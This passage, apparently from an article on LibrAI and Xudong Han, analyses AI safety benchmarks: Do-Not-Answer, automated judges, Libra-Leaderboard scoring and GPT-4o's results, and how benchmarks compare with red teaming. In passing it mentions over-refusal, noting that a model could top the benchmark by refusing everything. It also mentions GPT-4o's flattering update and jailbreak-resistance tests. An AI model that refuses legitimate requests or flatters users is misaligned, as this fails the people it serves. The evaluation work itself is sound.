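These 2023 results are for models that their developers have since replaced, but the comparison of judges is less dated. Labelling answers by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues tried two automatic judges. They gave GPT-4 the same guidelines as the human labellers, and they trained Longformer, a language model with fewer than 600 million parameters, on the human labels. They trained Longformer on answers from five of the models, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each model. A company can run a judge that small on its own computers and keep its data private.

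GPT-4's labels of answers as harmful or harmless matched human labels 98.4% of the time, and Longformer's matched 98.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues call these results comparable, but only 193 of the 5,634 answers were harmful, so labelling every answer harmless would have been right 96.6% of the time. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is a harder test because it combines precision $P$ with recall $R$. Averaged over harmful and harmless answers, it was 87.1 out of 100 for GPT-4 and 80.4 for Longformer, compared with about 49 for labelling every answer harmless.

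Longformer was therefore useful but clearly worse than GPT-4 at picking out the rare harmful answers. However, it ranked the six models in the same order as people did, while GPT-4 swapped ChatGPT and Claude. This gives some support to LibrAI's advertising of cheap automated safety checks, although Longformer was trained on thousands of human labels.

The dataset's main weakness, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model could get the best score by refusing everything. They also tested only single questions in English. In 2024 some of the same researchers, including Han, published a Chinese successor, which is listed on the ACL Anthology's author page for *Xudong Han*. They added questions to detect both needless refusals and missed dangers, and wrote separate criteria for each type of risk. Region-specific risks were the most common type across the five models they tested, so simply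 translating the English questions would probably have missed many risks.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, a benchmark from September 2026, cites both datasets. This shows that people in the field still know them, but not that anyone relies on them to test new models.

### Libra-Leaderboard

LibrAI made Do-Not-Answer part of a much larger project in December 2024. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a public ranking of 26 models from 14 organisations by both safety and capability. Li, Han and colleagues argue that existing rankings mostly reward capability and so give developers little reason to work on safety.

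The safety score draws on 57 datasets. Of these, 33 consist mainly of direct requests or questions, 18 test whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, four deal with conflicting instructions, and two check for needless refusals. Ten are LibrAI's own and draw on a 2024 survey of red-teaming research that Han co-wrote.

Each model has a capability score $x$ and a safety score $y$, both between 0 and 1. Its overall score is

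$$1-\sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2+(1-y)^2}{2}}$$

LibrAI's formula measures how close a model comes to a perfect 1 on both capability and safety. A model that scored 0.9 for capability and 0.5 for safety would have the same average, 0.7, as one that scored 0.7 for each. The formula would give the first model $1-\sqrt{(0.01+0.25)/2}\approx 0.64$ and the second $1-\sqrt{(0.09+0.09)/2}=0.70$.

The formula resembles the distance score in FairLib, Han's earlier toolkit, with safety in the place of fairness.

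Haonan Li told MBZUAI that the score "penalizes discrepancies between capability and safety scores" and that models should aim to reduce the gap. This is only partly right, because a model can raise its overall score while widening the gap. If a model with 0.7 for both raised its capability to 0.9, its overall score would rise to about 0.78. A model with 0.9 for capability and only 0.6 for safety would score about 0.71, still slightly higher than the model with 0.7 for both.

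That is sensible for a ranking, since nobody benefits from making a model less capable just to match its safety score. But it means a high overall score doesn't guarantee safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was stricter in this respect, because it rated a model by its worst category.

LibrAI planned to change the selection of datasets every quarter and publish the questions from the previous round. This was meant to stop developers from training their models on the test, a problem known as contamination. It helps less with datasets such as Do-Not-Answer, which anyone could already download.

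### GPT-4o on the leaderboard

The conference version, by Li, Han and colleagues (2025), includes scores for each safety test, though for 25 models instead of 26. GPT-4o came third with an average of 0.88, behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.90) and GPT-4 (0.89).

The gaps are so small that the order depends on how the tests are weighted. Li and colleagues also give averages for the four kinds of test. If each kind counts equally, GPT-4o moves ahead of both rivals with about 0.87, mainly because Haiku scored poorly on a test of keeping its instructions secret.

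The version on the leaderboard dates from August 2024, after the outside testing had ended, and LibrAI tested it only on text. So the score can't be used to check the red teamers' work, most of which involved speech.

GPT-4o scored 0.95 on Do-Not-Answer and 0.45 on a related dataset of requests meant to get past safeguards. All the models' scores on both tests are multiples of 0.05, so each model probably answered only about 20 questions per test. If so, a score of 0.95 means one bad answer. The drop to 0.45 is too large to be noise alone, but changing one or two answers could reverse many of the smaller differences between models.

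The grading may also have been biased. LibrAI used powerful models such as GPT-4 and Claude to grade many of the tests, and the five models with the highest safety averages all came from the makers of those two, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those five may also have been the safest. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 rated its own answers slightly more harshly than people did, which is some evidence against bias.

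One of the two tests for needless refusals shows a clearer warning sign. Thirteen models scored at least 0.80 on it, and the other twelve scored 0.20 or less. Mistral 7B scored 0.15, which would mean it refused nearly every harmless request, yet its score of 0 on a set of harmful requests would mean it refused none of those. That looks more like a grading fault than excessive caution, and a fault in one test matters a lot when there are only two.

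The leaderboard also included two tests for sycophancy, on which GPT-4o scored 0.70 and 0.75. Those scores were above average for the 25 models but well below GPT-4o's usual scores. These public tests were available four months before OpenAI's update made GPT-4o more flattering, though they might not have detected the kind of flattery users complained about.

### Later work (2025 and 2026)

In February 2025 LibrAI was working on a platform for organisations to assess AI systems for reliability and ethical compliance, which MBZUAI called LibrAI's flagship product. LibrAI also lists a tutorial on harmful content, deceptive behaviour and model consciousness at COLING 2025, a language-technology conference.

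A paper at the same conference described Loki, LibrAI's fact-checking tool. Loki splits a text into claims, picks out those worth checking, writes search queries, gathers evidence and helps verify each claim. It leaves the judgment to a person, such as a journalist or content moderator. This approach is more modest than Han's earlier slogan of "regulating AI with AI", and probably more realistic for disputed facts.

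Han's more recent papers cover a wider range of subjects. One returns to fairness with PromptDial, a set of 2,289 prompts from real users who differed in age, education, nationality and four other respects. The researchers used it to test whether models serve different groups equally well. They found performance gaps of up to 7.7%, and the differences were statistically significant in more than half of the 39 datasets they tried. The work applies the question from Han's doctorate to general-purpose models, whose users rarely state their demographic group.

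Another 2026 paper deals with private information that models reveal in their written reasoning. Han and four colleagues trained models to follow instructions in their reasoning as well as in their final answers. Scores on privacy tests rose by up to 51.9 percentage points, though the models sometimes became less useful. SCALAR, a benchmark from the same year, tests how well models understand long academic papers. It generates questions automatically from the papers' citations, so new questions can keep replacing old ones.

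Han has also helped to build models, as one of dozens of co-authors on Jais 2, a family of Arabic models, and Nanda, a Hindi model. Because he runs a public ranking, this adds to his potential conflicts of interest. The first leaderboard shows no sign of favouritism, though, as two earlier Jais models scored 0.65 and 0.63 for safety, close to the bottom.

### How benchmarks and red teaming differ

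With a benchmark, LibrAI could put the same questions to models from 14 organisations and compare the results. OpenAI could not compare models using its red teamers' findings alone, because the testers had different skills and the model kept changing. If they reported more problems in GPT-4o than an earlier team had in GPT-4, the new model might be less safe, or the new team might be larger or better.

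A benchmark covers only the dangers its creators thought to include. Wang and colleagues designed Do-Not-Answer for text-only models and left out risks from automation. Running its 939 questions would not have revealed GPT-4o's voice imitations, which people discovered by talking to the model.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, a problem called saturation. The average score was above 0.9 on about a third of Libra-Leaderboard's tests. Do-Not-Answer had an average of 0.90 and was no longer much use for distinguishing leading models. GPT-3.5 got a perfect score on it, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, the top model for safety overall, got 0.85.

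Red teaming and fixed tests work better together. Anthropic's red teamers had produced a public collection of 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from models. In 2023, Wang and colleagues wrote that the collection was hard to reuse because the models' responses had no labels. By 2024, LibrAI had turned it into one of its fixed tests, with a language model as the grader. OpenAI similarly built evaluations from its testers' recordings.

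The average score on Anthropic's old material was 0.96, so that material is now more useful for checking that known faults have not returned than for finding new ones. New tests therefore need a steady supply of new findings, and people are one of the main sources.

Red teamers can in turn use benchmark results to decide where to look. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.95 to 0.45 on related datasets, which suggests that a tester would learn more from varying difficult requests than from repeating plain ones. Routine checks can also deal with familiar problems, leaving expensive experts more time for unfamiliar ones. LibrAI's Safety Arena, where the public votes on models' answers, falls between benchmarking and red teaming because users choose their own questions. LibrAI had collected too few votes to include them in the leaderboard's first release.

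The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among AI companies for risk assessment, citing both its broader set of evaluations and its varied work with external testers.

No known source shows that Han's testing of GPT-4o shaped LibrAI's products, or that LibrAI's datasets shaped OpenAI's tests. Libra-Leaderboard came out after the testing, but its main parts probably came from elsewhere. Li and colleagues adapted its risk categories from Do-Not-Answer, its scoring resembles FairLib's, and most of its tests came from other researchers' datasets. Do-Not-Answer could have influenced the GPT-4o tests, since it was public well before they began and Han may have had its categories in mind, but this is speculation.
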